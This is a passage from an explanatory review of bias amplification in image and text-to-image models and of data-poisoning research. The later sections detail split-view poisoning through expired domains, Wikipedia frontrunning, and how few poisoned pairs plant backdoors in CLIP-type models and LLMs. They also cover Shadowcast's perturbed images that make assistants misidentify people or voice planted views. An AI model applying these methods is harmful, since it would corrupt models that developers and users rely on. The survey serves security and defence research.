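In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) investigated what drives amplification by building datasets whose skew they controlled exactly. They took standard collections of small pictures, randomly split the categories into two classes, and inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. The inverted and normal pictures represented two social groups. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other.

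Models consistently amplified the skew when inversion was partly correlated with class, and usually amplified it more as the skew grew. They did not amplify it when inversion was unrelated to class, because there was no skew to exaggerate, or when inversion matched class perfectly, because the skew was already at its maximum.

Hall and colleagues' most informative result is that amplification depended on how easy the group was to recognise compared with the class. Inversion is much easier to spot than the content of a picture, so early in training the models relied on it and amplified the skew strongly. Amplification declined as they learned to recognise the content. When the roles were swapped, so that inversion was the class to predict and content was the group, the models reduced the skew early in training. In a further test, the researchers blended two pictures, one showing the class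 and the other the group. The models reduced the skew when the class picture was more visible and amplified it when the group picture was more visible.

By this logic, a model should amplify the skew in its data when a person's gender is easier to see than their job, which is presumably true of many photographs. But this extrapolates from small classifiers with two classes and two artificial groups.

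Models of intermediate capacity amplified the skew least. Hall and colleagues suspect that small models have to rely on the easiest clue, while large ones can use the group as an extra clue to become more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification, but models trained on very little data also amplified less, perhaps because they had not learned the skew properly. Tuning for accuracy didn't solve the problem, because minimising amplification took more regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) than maximising accuracy did.

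*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) derives formulas for when a model amplifies or reduces a disparity, and checks them against experiments.

Amplification also varies between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Wang and Russakovsky trained three well-known architectures five times each on celebrity photographs, and the ranges of amplification overlapped too much to say which architecture amplified more. They also surveyed 48 fairness papers, 25 of which reported no margin of error.

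### Captions that give away gender

A caption can reinforce a stereotype without getting anyone's gender wrong. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, therefore tested how much a caption reveals after the gendered words have gone. They masked words such as "woman" and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from the rest, for instance from a white dress and an umbrella. They did this once for the captions that people had written for MSCOCO and once for the captions that a model produced. The measure, LIC, is the difference:

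LIC = score for the model's captions − score for the human captions

Each score is the classifier's average confidence in its answer, with wrong answers counted as zero. A classifier that only guesses scores 25 out of 100, because it is right half the time with 50% confidence.

All nine captioning models had a positive LIC for gender, from 3.7 to 11.8, and for skin tone, from 4.5 to 8.6. Even so, most of the gender information was already in the human captions. For OSCAR, the most accurate of the nine, the human captions scored 39.3, which is 14.3 points above guessing, and the model's captions scored 48.5, another 9.2 points higher.

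Equalizer, a model designed to reduce bias, had the highest LIC for gender. It learns to choose gendered words by looking at the person instead of the background. Compared with the same model without this correction, it cut gender mistakes from 12.9% to 7.7%, but LIC rose from 7.2 to 11.8. When it got the gender right, it tended to add words associated with that gender, whether or not they fit the picture. Wang and Russakovsky had noticed the same tradeoff in individual captions, where less task-to-group error came with more group-to-task error.

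Hirota and colleagues conclude that all the models amplify gender bias, but that result depends on which language model the classifier uses. With a fine-tuned version of BERT, one captioner's LIC was −0.8 and another's was 0.3. The ranking was more consistent, since the same models scored lowest and highest with each language model.

Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) point out in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* that LIC does not show whether a captioner wrote "knife" because the image showed a woman or "woman" because it showed a knife. LIC also failed their controlled test. They selected human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs, such as men lying on beds and women sitting on them. As they increased the imbalance in verbs from 30 versus 20 to 45 versus 5, LIC's score for the captions fell from 0.65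 to 0.60, stayed there, and then rose to 0.72. The score behind their own measure, DBAC, rose steadily from 0.64 to 0.89.

DBAC applies the directional idea to whole sentences. It compares a bias score for the model's captions (M) with one for the human captions (H):

DBAC = (M − H) / (M + H)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and each direction has a separate version of the metric. *DPA* (2024) had already used a trained predictor to measure direction, but only for labels. When Nair and colleagues progressively hid the people in MSCOCO pictures, the captioner BLIP relied more on nearby objects to guess gender, and its task-to-group score rose from 0.10 to 0.33, while LIC fell almost to zero. One weakness of DBAC is that it assumes only the object words in a sentence carry the bias.

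A strict test of amplification is often impossible for newer systems. Nair and colleagues examined 13 captioners, but three of them, including LLaVA, had not trained on MSCOCO's captions. Comparing these three with those captions shows how they differ from one set of human writers, not whether they amplify the skew in their own training data. The older measures are still used; for example, Ramos and colleagues applied both the directional measure and LIC to their systems built on CLIP.

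### The dispute over text-to-image models

A text-to-image model can draw a different person each time instead of settling on one best answer. If women appear in 10% of its training images, a model that has learned the data well should therefore show women in 10% of its pictures. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) asked why Stable Diffusion nevertheless seemed to exaggerate the skew in its data.

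They generated pictures of 62 occupations with four prompts that name no gender, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [OCCUPATION]", making 500 pictures per prompt and occupation. For the data, they sampled 500 LAION images per occupation whose captions mention it. CLIP labelled perceived gender in both sets, and the team kept only pictures with one face and a confident label. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, then

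amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The team left out occupations whose skew changed direction. For the rest, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify by 12.57 points on average.

But the captions differed from the prompts, none of which mentioned gender. On average, 59.5% of an occupation's captions specified whether the person was a man or a woman. People seem to mention gender more when it is unexpected. For example, captions mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

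An invented set of 1,000 captions containing "mechanic" shows why this matters:

| Captions | Number | Pictures showing women |
|---|---|---|
| Name no gender | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Name a gender | 300 | 150 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 220 (22%) |

A prompt for just "a mechanic" resembles the 700 unmarked captions, so a model that has learned them faithfully will show 10% women. The same pictures show amplification of |10 − 50| − |22 − 50| = 12 points when measured against the whole set, which is 22% women, but zero when measured against the unmarked captions.

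Seshadri and colleagues tried several ways of making the comparison fairer. They dropped the captions that name a gender, picked the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt, and did both together. The second approach also deals with words that have several meanings. Captions with "president" often refer to the head of a company or association, while the model usually drew a head of state. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percentage points, were:

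| Training captions used | Average of four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Those naming no gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Those closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Closest, and naming no gender | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About a third of the apparent amplification remained after the strictest matching, mostly with two of the four prompts. The remainder was statistically significant for the "portrait" prompt and one that showed people at work, but not for the other two. Version 1.5 gave similar results, with average amplification falling from 12.07 to 3.59.

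Finally, the team used the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Most of those captions name a gender, and the model drew that gender 98.4% of the time, which lowers the average. For captions that name no gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Those captions may still contain clues to gender, such as clothing, and Seshadri and colleagues describe the test as a lower bound.

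The matched figures may not be the only correct ones. Choosing which captions resemble a prompt is a judgement, and a strict enough selection could account for almost any difference. The unmatched gap of 12.57 points is also real, since a short prompt does produce a more skewed set of mechanics than LAION contains. But that gap comes largely from how people write captions, so the matched comparison is much better evidence of whether the model itself distorts what it learned.

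An earlier study by Friedrich and colleagues, which selected LAION images by their similarity to the prompt instead of by caption, did report amplification in Stable Diffusion. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls the evidence inconclusive and points out that a keyword search can miss relevant images. Neither selection method can show how much of the remaining skew came from CLIP's text encoder, because CLIP's training data is private.

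### Generators without prompts

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of matching captions by training image generators that use no text. They trained them on two collections with existing labels, celebrity faces (CelebA) and clothes (DeepFashion). They used the same classifier to label the real and generated pictures, and compared how often each attribute appeared in each set.

The shifts were small. For attributes that are clearly present or absent, the diffusion models' average shift was 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that come in degrees, the averages were 3.25 and 4.73. Zhang and colleagues trace the larger shifts to the classifier. When many pictures lie close to its line between "yes" and "no", a slight change moves many of them across it. Some reported amplification could arise in the same way.

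The study measures the size of each shift but not whether the skew grew or shrank, so it can't show that the models amplify skew. It is evidence that a generator can reproduce its data quite closely, at least on these two collections. A BigGAN model, an older type of generator, produced larger shifts than a diffusion model with similar image quality, so realistic pictures don't guarantee the right proportions.

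### How sampling changes the skew

Commercial and open text-to-image systems add something that Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out. At each step from noise to image, the model estimates what to change both with the prompt and without it. A setting called guidance then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate with prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

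A larger w makes the picture fit the prompt better but reduces variety. In an idealised case, which real sampling only approximates, it also changes the share of each group in the generated pictures. Each group's share of the pictures matching the prompt is multiplied by the ratio of that share to the group's share of all pictures, raised to the power w. Suppose 70% of lawyer pictures show men, compared with 50% of all pictures. With w = 1, men get a weight of 0.7 × (0.7 / 0.5) = 0.98 and women 0.3 × (0.3 / 0.5) = 0.18, so 84% of the generated lawyers are men. If 70% of all pictures showed men, the share would stay at 70%, because men would be no more common among lawyers than in the data as a whole.

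Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) attribute the exaggeration to this sampling stage in *How I Met Your Bias*, first released in December 2025. They kept trained diffusion models fixed and changed only the settings used to generate images. In one dataset of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, each digit usually appeared with a particular colour. The generated digits matched their usual colours less often than in the training data when guidance was low and more often when it was high, so the same model could reduce or amplify the skew. Increasing the number of sampling steps had a similar effect.

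Injecting extra noise on the way from noise to image increased the skew, although the team had expected departures from a fixed path to produce more rare combinations. Numerical errors from using few steps did seem to have that effect. They suggest that most paths lead to common combinations, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those, but they did not test this hypothesis directly.

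The results for pictures of people are harder to interpret. The team also trained a model on faces in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. The paper gives the share of faces that fit this pattern as 95% in the text and 99.5% in a figure. If 97% of the faces the model produced fit the pattern, it would have amplified the skew if the true share was 95%, but reduced it if the true share was 99.5%.

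For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced between 94.9% and 98.7% men, and the share rose with the number of steps. Roos and colleagues acknowledge that this change in skew may or may not be amplification. They did not estimate the corresponding share in LAION, which would have required the laborious matching that Seshadri and colleagues carried out. Developers could reduce the skew by using fewer steps, with little loss in image quality, since a measure of quality levelled off while the skew was still rising, but even the least skewed setting produced 19 men for every woman.

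Guidance might explain some of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues could not. Repeating their matched comparison at several guidance settings would test this.

### Training new models on generated images

Generated pictures also end up on the web, where developers may collect them to train the next models. If each generation of models exaggerated the skew a little, it could build up. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, simulated this by replacing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the pictures in two datasets, CC3M and MSCOCO, with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained OpenCLIP models on CC3M, which was collected from the web, and two captioning models on MSCOCO.

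Skew did not rise consistently as the share of generated pictures grew. In image search on CC3M, the accuracy gap widened between age groups, narrowed between men and women, and stayed the same between lighter and darker skin. Half of the OpenCLIP results showed no clear trend. In one captioning model, LIC for skin tone rose from 1.1 with no generated pictures to 3.1 with 100%. In the other, LIC for skin tone was 2.2 at both of those shares, while LIC for gender rose from 3.6 with no generated pictures to 7.6 with 20%, then fell to 2.2 with 100%.

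Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original datasets were already heavily skewed, so generated pictures with a similar skew would change little. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in groups, which may have left the new models with less to learn about gender and age. A generator that rendered those faces clearly would remove this accidental benefit.

The design may also understate the risk. The team used the datasets' original captions as prompts, the condition under which Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification. People who post generated pictures may write much shorter prompts, which produce a stronger skew. The experiment also covered only one round of retraining, on less than 1% as much data as the original CLIP. It shows that generated pictures do not automatically make the next model more biased, but it provides little evidence about several rounds at web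 scale. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work by Taori and colleagues that found repeated rounds can worsen a dataset's biases.

### Heavy skew without amplification

Fair comparisons support narrower claims than the original ones. Recognition models can infer gender from nearby objects more strongly than their data justify, and this was still true after Wang and Russakovsky corrected the threshold responsible for most of the average amplification on MSCOCO. Captioning models probably add some gendered detail, although the amount depends on the measure. Stable Diffusion exaggerates occupational skew by a few points with some prompts and by no detectable amount with others. The experiments with coloured digits show that sampling settings can amplify a skew, but they do not measure the size of this effect in Stable Diffusion.

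Users can still get unbalanced results. As *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains, a model can treat men and women differently without amplifying the bias in its data. Seshadri and colleagues illustrate this with engineers. Women appear in 25% of the training pictures of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions name no gender, and in 10% of the model's pictures. The model shows no amplification compared with the training pictures whose captions name no gender, but 90% of the engineers it shows are still men. A short prompt matches the most skewed part of the data, because the pictures that would balance it have captions that say "female engineer".

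The result also depends on the standard of comparison, and the training data may not be the right one. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that filled in pronouns for occupations. Its task-to-group amplification was +0.14 when compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", but −0.13 when the same answers were compared with US employment figures. A developer who removed all amplification from the engineer pictures would still get 10% women, and would have to choose a target other than the data to change that figure.

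## Whether outsiders can poison training data, and how much poison is needed

None of the skews described so far needed an attacker. To plant one, an outsider has to get enough chosen image-text pairs into the training data to change what the model learns. Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can do this. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked whether the assumption holds for datasets that people actually use.

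### Buying the addresses behind the links

Datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of links to pictures, and an attacker can swap the pictures behind the links. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and a later user see different pictures at the same address. Domain names are leased, so an attacker can wait for a lease to lapse, take over the domain, and serve any picture from the old address. The attacker can't edit the captions or add entries to the list, but they know exactly which addresses are in the dataset, so they don't have to guess what a crawler will pick up.

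To measure how many images an outsider could gain control of by buying expired domains, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets from each of two data centres, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also selling it. They excluded domains that speculators had already bought. In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05% of the images. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01%, or about 40,000 images. The price is low because one cheap domain can host many of the images in a dataset.

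Older datasets tended to be more exposed. PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, had 6.48% of its images on expired domains. But new datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

A swapped picture only matters if someone downloads it afterwards. The team therefore bought six expired domains per dataset and logged requests over the following year. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. This excluded ordinary web crawlers. LAION-400M had at least ten such downloads a month, and the team reported more than 800 across all the datasets in six months. They did not poison any of these downloads. Their server answered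 every image request with an error, which downloading tools skip.

They also checked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million pairs, was the easiest to check because they had the original pictures. Only one of its larger domains had changed hands and begun returning different images, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, 183 million images across 4.2 million domains had changed by August 2022. They inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing that looked malicious. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a small attack would be easy to miss among so many harmless changes.

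### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Attackers can poison training data taken from Wikipedia without owning the site. Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site produces twice a month. If a malicious edit is live when a page is copied, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it a minute later. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, so an attacker usually has to make the edit just before the page is copied. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

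The attack depends on knowing when a given article will be copied. Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so the team could use the previous snapshot to estimate when each article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. To see how long malicious edits last, they studied 18 months of edit history and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

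Combining the two, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. The paper describes this as being able to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but an attacker would have to try to edit every article to do so. At this rate, altering 100 articles in the snapshot would take about 1,500 edits. The estimate could be too low because it counts an edit as a failure whenever it might have come too late, or too high because it ignores Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its ability to block attackers. In 22 of 35 other languages, edits were more likely to reach the snapshot than in English.

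This part of the study was also passive, as the team made no edits to Wikipedia. They told researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, about the weakness, and the researchers acknowledged it. Frontrunning is mainly a threat to language models, although some image datasets link to many pictures from Wikipedia articles.

### What content hashes protect, and what they cost

The standard protection against swapped files is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different string, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible. If maintainers publish a hash for each image, the downloading software can hash each file it receives and discard any that don't match. This catches even a skilfully made replacement, but not one swapped in before the maintainers computed the hash.

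Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website compresses its pictures again or replaces them with larger versions. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions, using a copy from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Checking would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, most of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash, so using one would give up most of the protection.

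Wikipedia needs a different solution because its contents are supposed to change. It could copy articles in random order, so that attackers can't predict when to make their edits, or delay releasing each snapshot and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in the meantime. The team estimates that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

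The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference objected that split-view poisoning works only where "standard integrity protection measures are absent", and so reveals no flaw in established security methods. The team replied that large datasets had lacked those measures for a decade, and that three more had been released without hashes since the paper first appeared. The reviewers have a point, since hashing is old and effective, but many developers will decline to use it because it discards most of the remaining images.

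### Whether the opening remains

The team warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of them, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, now come with image hashes. The team also updated img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains, with an option to check these hashes.

LAION (2024) confirms that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 because of this research. It used them again for Re-LAION-5B, a revised version with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION released this version in August 2024 after removing links to suspected child abuse images. Heise's *RE-LAION-5B* notes that the new version is still a list of links. LAION states that comparing hashes ensures that a training set built from the list contains only previously checked images.

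That is true only for people who make the comparison. According to its PyPI page, *img2dataset* leaves verification off by default. The page recommends the check to anyone who wants to be "extra safe" and warns that it will also reject some perfectly good images. Split-view poisoning therefore remains possible against anyone who downloads one of these datasets with the default settings.

The current opportunity for attackers is harder to estimate because the counts of expired domains date from 2022. More domains will have lapsed since then, but developers may also be downloading these datasets less often. Lists of links are still in use. LAION's *Open by default* page, for example, describes a video dataset with 1.3 billion addresses, though these point to video platforms, whose domains are much less likely to expire than those of small websites.

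A company that crawls the web itself and keeps the files it has checked is not exposed to later swaps. An outsider can still publish poisoned pages, but can't be sure that the crawler will collect them. The company may find it difficult to tell afterwards whether it did. Trail of Bits, the security firm behind the dataset-fingerprinting tool *Datasig* (2025), asserts that most organisations can't say what data they used to train a model. The firm gives no figures and has a tool to promote, but a developer without records of its training data would struggle to trace a poisoned image.

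### How few pairs are enough in small experiments

Researchers studied how much poison is needed before they studied whether outsiders can add it. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-type models from scratch on the three million image-caption pairs of Conceptual Captions. In their targeted attack, they chose one picture and a false label, such as "basketball", then added copies of the picture to the training data with captions that mentioned the label.

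The captions had to vary because contrastive training can bring a picture and its caption together by moving either one's vector. With only one caption, training could move the caption's vector and leave the picture's where it was. Pairing the picture with many different basketball captions makes it simpler to move the picture's vector instead.

Three poisoned image-text pairs in a dataset of three million were enough to make the model give a particular picture the attacker's chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

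A backdoor has to work on any picture that contains the trigger, so it needs more poison. Carlini and Terzis added a checkerboard patch to 300 different pictures, or 0.01% of the dataset, and gave those pictures captions for the target label. The patch covered less than 1% of each picture, and the backdoor worked about half the time. Larger models were easier to attack. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million learned it in every run.

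Those experiments targeted the image encoder. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022), Yang, He and colleagues tested whether poison could also redirect text searches for images. They started from OpenAI's trained CLIP and poisoned the much smaller dataset used to fine-tune it, pairing captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. The 125 poisoned pairs made up 0.08% of that dataset. After fine-tuning, 94% of searches for sheep had an aeroplane among the top ten results, compared with 3% before.

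Freezing one of the encoders did not prevent this. The figure was 92% when only the image encoder was trained and 91% when only the text encoder was. The choice of target mattered more. Across all pairs of the 20 categories, the attack was noticeably weaker when the target was "person". Yang and colleagues point out that people also appear in many pictures from other categories, such as chairs and televisions, so there were more genuine pictures of people to counteract the poison.

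*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, November 2025) presented a method that makes better use of each poisoned caption. A caption about one thing usually also describes its surroundings, which may weaken the link the attacker wants. The team therefore ranked captions by how well the background details fit the target label, then used a language generator to write more captions like the best ones. The generator was needed because, in a collection of a million captions, more than half of the 1,000 labels had too few suitable examples.

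Researchers trained models from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, with 35 poisoned captions for each of 24 pictures. The attack succeeded for 23 of the 24, while Yang and colleagues' method succeeded for 15. The researchers also planted a backdoor with a made-up word as the trigger, using five poisoned captions for each of 20 pictures of boats. When they added the word to unrelated search queries, the top result was a boat 93% of the time.

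The models in these tests were weak even without poison. They labelled only 33% of ordinary test pictures correctly when trained on Conceptual Captions, and 11% when trained on the other dataset. The attack also requires control of the captions, which someone who buys an expired domain does not have. It suits an attacker who publishes new pages before a crawl.

### From three million pairs to 400 million

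An outsider seems able to poison more than enough training data to plant a backdoor. For $60, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 image-text pairs, which is more than 130 times the 300 that Carlini and Terzis needed.

However, the attackers chose the captions for the 300 pairs, while the 40,000 have captions from their original websites, most of which would be useless for connecting a picture with basketball. The 40,000 are also part of a dataset more than 100 times larger, so genuine pairs might outweigh the poisoned ones.

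Carlini and colleagues tested this by training an OpenCLIP model on LAION-400M. They picked ten labels, such as "apple", and for each one found 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to images on domains that could be bought. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced those 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture and kept the captions. The trained model gave the picture the false label in six of the ten cases. In a second set of ten, they used captions that LAION had marked as unsafe to make Stable Diffusion's filter for sexual content flag harmless pictures. This worked in nine cases.

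This experiment is the best evidence that the threat is real, because it used the full-size dataset and captions an attacker could actually have obtained. Each attack changed just 0.00025% of the data. The $60 figure doesn't apply here, because the team needed particular captions and not just the cheapest images, so they allowed up to $1,000 for the domains in each set of ten. They tested only targeted attacks on chosen pictures, so the experiment does not show that a backdoor would work at this scale. All the results come from one trained model.

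Several ordinary steps in preparing data could weaken such an attack, most obviously filtering out image-caption pairs that don't match. Yang and colleagues scored their poisoned dataset with a separate CLIP model and removed every pair with a similarity below 0.2. When they searched for sheep using a model trained on the remaining pairs, the highest-ranked aeroplane came 49th on average, instead of second. LAION's own filter can't catch images swapped after it ran, but developers who repeated the filtering after downloading would probably stop many crude swaps, including the kind in the LAION experiment. An attacker could respond with clean-label poison, but would need more of it.

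Removing duplicates should also help, since a targeted attack repeats one picture many times. But Carlini and Terzis report that attackers can easily evade filters for exact copies, without weakening the attack, by adding faint noise to each copy or changing a few words in the captions. They argue that determined attackers will always be able to evade filters that also catch near-copies. They base this prediction on the long failure to make image classifiers robust against deliberate manipulation, and did not test it on a large dataset.

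Later training on clean data can remove poison, but the results vary widely. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned model on another dataset, the share of sheep searches with an aeroplane in the top ten fell from 94% to 3% after 50 steps, or 6,400 pairs. The poison Yao and colleagues tested was much harder to remove. CleanCLIP, a defence designed to break planted links by fine-tuning a model on clean pairs, used 100,000 pairs and still left 75% of the attacks working. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues added their poison during a short round of fine-tuning, while Yao and colleagues had it in the data from the start, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

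### Counting poison by number or by share

A larger dataset is harder to poison if the attack needs a fixed share of the data, because the attacker has to supply more poisoned examples. If the attack needs a fixed number of examples, a larger dataset gives no protection, and it draws on more websites through which poison can enter.

The most thorough test of how much poison is needed concerns language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, as is common practice. To the training text they added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model a backdoor, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although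 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poison. This agrees with the finding that larger CLIP-type models are easier to backdoor.

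For images, the evidence is thinner. These are the attacks on models trained from scratch that aimed to give a single picture a false label:

| Experiment | Pairs in the dataset | Poisoned pairs per picture | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Yao and colleagues | 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | 96% |
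| Carlini and colleagues | 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |

The LAION experiment used over 300 times as many poisoned pairs as the smallest attack, in a dataset over 130 times as large. Poisoned pairs therefore made up a larger share of the data, so the experiment's success does not show that a fixed number is enough whatever the dataset's size. It also does not show that 1,000 pairs were necessary, since the team reports no attempt with fewer.

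Carlini and Terzis varied the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed. To save computing time, they measured how similar the vectors of any two pictures with the patch became, instead of counting successful attacks. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets from 50,000 to three million pairs. With 75, it was just as strong in the smaller datasets but weakened once they grew beyond a million. A fixed number was enough over a wide range of dataset sizes, but the number needed seems to rise eventually. They kept the model the same size, so any advantage that larger models have in learning from few examples could not offset the dilution.

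The language-model result may not apply to contrastive models. A language model learns to predict text, while a contrastive model learns by comparing image-text pairs within a batch, so poison may build up differently in the two. Souly and colleagues tested only a few narrow behaviours. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not check whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

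An attacker who wants to shift a common social association will probably need to poison a certain share of the relevant examples, even if a small fixed number is enough to plant a rare trigger. A checkerboard patch or an odd phrase hardly ever occurs in genuine data, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it from the poison. The word "engineer" appears in many genuine captions, and each of those image-caption pairs reinforces the existing association. The difficulty of redirecting searches to "person" also supports this explanation. If a dataset had 100,000 genuine pictures of engineers, adding 250 more would change the share of women among them by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

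## Experiments that plant a chosen skew or judgement through training data

The attack on LAION-400M made a model misread a few chosen pictures. An attacker with social or political aims would want a broader effect, such as a model that treats one group worse than another or gives every user slanted answers.

The first experiments used ordinary classifiers, which predict things like credit risk from a table of facts about each person. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) calculated which training examples to add to make a classifier's errors fall more heavily on one group than another. The attack still worked when they calculated the examples on a substitute model and used them against a different one. Mehrabi and colleagues (2021) proposed two methods in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. One places poisoned examples close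 to chosen people in the data to make the classifier decide wrongly about them. The other searches for examples that make the classifier's decisions correlate as strongly as possible with an attribute such as gender.

Earlier poisoning attacks were designed to lower accuracy or cause particular mistakes, while the attacks in these two studies were designed to make models unfair. An auditor can find this unfairness by comparing error rates between groups, but a model that generates text or images is harder to check because an attacker can slant its output without causing anything a user would recognise as an error.

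### Photographs that people and encoders see differently

Shadowcast, the attack by Xu and colleagues, targets assistants that answer questions about images. Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Adding photographs of Trump captioned "Joe Biden" might work, but anyone who looked through the data would notice them. The attacker instead starts with a photograph of Biden and a caption that correctly describes it, then alters the photograph slightly:

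minimise ‖F(x′) − F(x_Trump)‖, with every pixel value of x′ within 8/255 of the Biden photograph

Here F is the image encoder, x′ is the altered photograph and x_Trump is a photograph of Trump. The limit of 8/255 is about 3% of the range from black to white, so a person still sees Biden above a caption about Biden. The language model receives only the encoder's output, which now resembles that of a Trump photograph, and learns to respond to it with "Joe Biden". When a user later uploads an ordinary photograph of Trump, the assistant identifies him as Joe Biden.

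Developers usually freeze the encoder, which probably helps the attacker. If the encoder is public, the attacker can calculate the same vectors the finished assistant will use.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 detailed image descriptions plus some poisoned ones, then tested it on 200 new photographs per task. One task was to make the model identify Trump as Biden, and an answer counted as a success if it named Biden and did not name Trump. A second task was to make it mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light. With 30 poisoned examples, success passed 60%. With 50, or 1.4% of the data, it passed 95% on the Trump task and 80% on the warning-light task. The model's scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed.

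Two further tasks planted a judgement instead of a name. One was to describe junk food as healthy, and the other was to describe playing video games as good for children's physical health. An ordinary description of a nutritious meal may not mention health, so the team had a language model rewrite each caption to stress the health benefits. The poisoned assistants then produced fluent reasons for the planted view.

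In the second of these tasks, a model trained only on clean data already described video games as good for physical health for about half of the test images. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the model was neutral and that the attack can shift it from there. But it also means that the attack's success rate should be compared with about 50% instead of zero.

A language model labelled whether each answer expressed the planted view, and human evaluators agreed with its labels on 99% of 270 answers per task. People also rated the answers' coherence and fit with the image. Coherence held up, while the fit declined slightly for the junk food task. These ratings are good evidence that the answers read naturally, but they don't show that the answers persuade anyone, since nobody measured what readers believed afterwards.

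To test whether the attack works without access to the target's encoder, the team made poisoned images with two other assistants, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and used them against LLaVA-1.5. The attack was weaker but generally still worked, and adding more poisoned images made it stronger in every case except the junk food task with MiniGPT-v2. It also worked when images were randomly cropped and resized during training, and it remained effective on three of the four tasks when the images were compressed as JPEGs.

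### Altering only the images

Shadowcast's pairs are clean-label in the usual sense because each caption fits its image. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the attacker starts with existing pairs and may change only the images. Shadowcast doesn't meet this definition because it rewrites the captions. The difference matters in practice because someone who buys an expired domain can change only the images.

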